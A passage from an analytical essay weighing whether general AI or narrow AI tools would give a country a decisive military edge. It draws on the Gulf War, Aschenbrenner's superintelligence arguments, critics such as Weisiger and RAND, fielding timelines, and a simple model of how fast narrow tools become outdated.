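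Missile defences might stop the few missiles that survived, as Aschenbrenner hopes, but nobody could test the whole plan in advance. The Gulf War is also evidence against him. The coalition had the technological lead he describes and command of the air, but it hunted Iraq's mobile missile launchers for weeks and probably destroyed very few.

### Would general AI create such a lead?

The Gulf War can't settle this, because human engineers built the coalition's lead over about two decades. Much of their work was invention, which automated scientists might speed up greatly. Such scientists might have fixed the tank-hunting submunitions whose miniature radars failed in testing. But Assault Breaker also suffered because the Army and the Air Force could not agree on how to share information, and more scientists would not have resolved that disagreement.

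Some critics doubt that AI will be capable enough soon. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) argued that language models could not reason and would not become reliable researchers by 2027. Its evidence included GPT-4's failure at long multiplication and a best score of 43 per cent on a set of abstract puzzles. Later models have overcome most of these failures. The paper's point that a model trained on text may lack tacit knowledge has held up better. Weapons engineering depends heavily on that knowledge, though AI could acquire some of it by running its own experiments.

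Weisiger raises a different objection, that even a perfect strategist loses some of the time because both sides in a war avoid being predictable. Germany's attack on France in 1940 succeeded, but it was a gamble that could have ended with the German army cut off. Even the best plan a superintelligence could have found would have been a gamble. Burdette's team points out that a superintelligent system cannot analyse information it doesn't have. An enemy can exploit this with decoys, false radio traffic and movements timed to avoid satellites.

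The RAND team adds that combining reports from many sensors is "NP-hard", a term for problems that no known method can solve quickly in every case. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because planning delivery routes is also NP-hard and delivery companies find good enough routes every day.

These arguments concern the limits of what intelligence can do with a given set of weapons. They are less effective against Aschenbrenner's main claim that superintelligence would invent new ones. Weisiger replies that any weapon that gives one side a large advantage becomes the enemy's first target, so what it can achieve is limited by how fast its owner can replace losses. This limit largely disappears if robots can build robot factories within a few years. But a country could have brilliant designs and too few weapons if factories, mines and power stations take as long to build as they do now. Much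 of the disagreement therefore depends on how fast AI can expand industry, which is the indirect path that Ding and Dafoe accuse other writers of ignoring.

### Could anyone field it in time?

A lead in research becomes a military lead only when units have the new weapons and know how to use them. Suppose one country develops superintelligence two years before its rival but needs three years to design, build and distribute the weapons it invents. By then the rival has had superintelligence for a year and has started on countermeasures. If the rival also needs three years to field its weapons, only the leader's forces have such weapons for two years. If the rival needs only two years, perhaps because it copies what it sees, the leader's advantage lasts one year.

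The leading country would also have to act while its advantage lasted. The United States did not use its early monopoly on nuclear weapons to disarm the Soviet Union. A government might similarly hesitate to use weapons it had never tried in battle.

Small Wars Journal doubles the most pessimistic forecast it cites from technology leaders and still expects AGI by 2035, which it warns leaves the Pentagon little time to prepare. It acknowledges that many analysts think such forecasts underrate real-world friction. Aschenbrenner also acknowledges this friction in passing, writing of "many frictions". A later review, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds the predictions he attached dates to more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Fielding a new military in a year or two would depend heavily on politics.

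Cyberattack is the exception because a new hacking tool needs no factory, so it is the most believable way for a lead of a few months to matter. Weisiger agrees that AGI might be most effective in cyberattack but notes that it has no reliable way into systems with no outside connection. Attackers do sometimes get in, as when the Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges in an isolated Iranian nuclear plant, reportedly after someone carried it in on a portable drive. Such an attack needs help from a person or a supplier, so it would be hard to repeat against thousands of systems at once.

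Horowitz doubts that any country would gain a long enough lead in general AI to lock in its advantage, and the short leads between today's models support his view. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) think the belief in an overwhelming first-mover advantage is dangerous in itself, because it drives an all-out race. They propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled forces. This makes sense even if there is a fair chance that Aschenbrenner is right, because a country that can survive a rival's short lead has less reason to attack out of fear of it.

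### Being better at the tasks that settle battles

Supporters of narrow AI can accept that general AI would be far more capable and still doubt that it would win more battles. An army needs to be better at the tasks that decide a battle, and most of what a general system can do isn't among them. The coalition's weapons had a narrow range of uses, but they let its forces see at night, hit their targets and get past Iraq's air defences. Being able to translate a manual would not help a drone keep following its target after jamming cuts its radio link.

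Weisiger's essay supports this argument, although it is about AGI. He thinks many of the benefits of speed will arrive well before AGI. In his view, armed forces that use AI well will pull further ahead of those that don't use it, while AGI would add less against an advanced opponent. If so, a country could get most of the military gains by spreading dependable narrow software through its forces, as Robert Work wanted.

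A supporter of narrow AI has to know which tasks will decide the battle, and the enemy can influence which tasks those are. *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes how the United States dominated the air over Iran. Iran still launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region in 39 days, an average of about 170 a day. American forces were better at the tasks they had prepared for, but Iran shifted the contest to whether its neighbours and Gulf shipping could withstand cheap, repeated attacks.

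General AI might have helped the United States notice that change sooner. A good staff officer might have done the same, and some American officers did warn about the strait.

### When narrow tools cannot keep up

The case for narrow AI fails if a rival's general agents can change the contest faster than people can rebuild their narrow tools. Every narrow tool works until the enemy finds a countermeasure. If this takes c days, and the owner then needs r days to rebuild the tool, the tool works for this share of the time:

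c ÷ (c + r)

Suppose an army's vehicle-recognition software works for 28 days before the enemy finds a camouflage pattern that defeats it, and engineers then need 14 days to retrain it. The software works two-thirds of the time, which makes it worth having. Now suppose the enemy's AI agents test thousands of patterns in simulation and defeat each retrained version in two days. The software then works only one-eighth of the time, even though retraining takes no longer than before. If the army uses its own agents to cut retraining to two days, the share rises to half.

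These numbers are invented, and the model assumes that the enemy can use a new pattern as soon as an agent finds it. In practice the enemy would have to paint or cover thousands of vehicles, which might take weeks however quickly the agents work. Narrow tools should therefore become outdated soonest where both the weapon and the countermeasure are software, as in hacking, jamming and false radio signals, and last longer where the enemy has to manufacture something.

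General agents may also win by making decisions faster. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that the American staff system, which descends from Napoleon's, is too slow, and that AI can shorten some staff decisions from days to minutes. Agents would have the smallest advantage over narrow tools in a battle that went as planned, because narrow tools can speed up steps their designers anticipated. An agent could also deal with a broken supply route or a new kind of enemy drone the day it appeared, without waiting for anyone to build a tool for it.

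Narrow AI would fail most seriously if a rival invented a new kind of weapon. A program that recognises tanks is useless against an enemy who no longer uses them, and retraining it faster does not help if nobody has worked out what it should recognise instead. Aschenbrenner's argument is most persuasive here, because Iraq's equipment was designed for a kind of war that the coalition did not fight.

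An army can use general intelligence to develop narrow weapons. People designed, repaired and improved the single-purpose machines that the coalition used in the 1991 Gulf War. A modern army could put small, dependable programs in its drones and have general AI agents rewrite them in its laboratories and workshops. The drones would be no more general than a laser-guided bomb. But to change them as fast as a rival changed its own, the army would need access to general AI about as good as the rival's, even if it never used general AI near the front.
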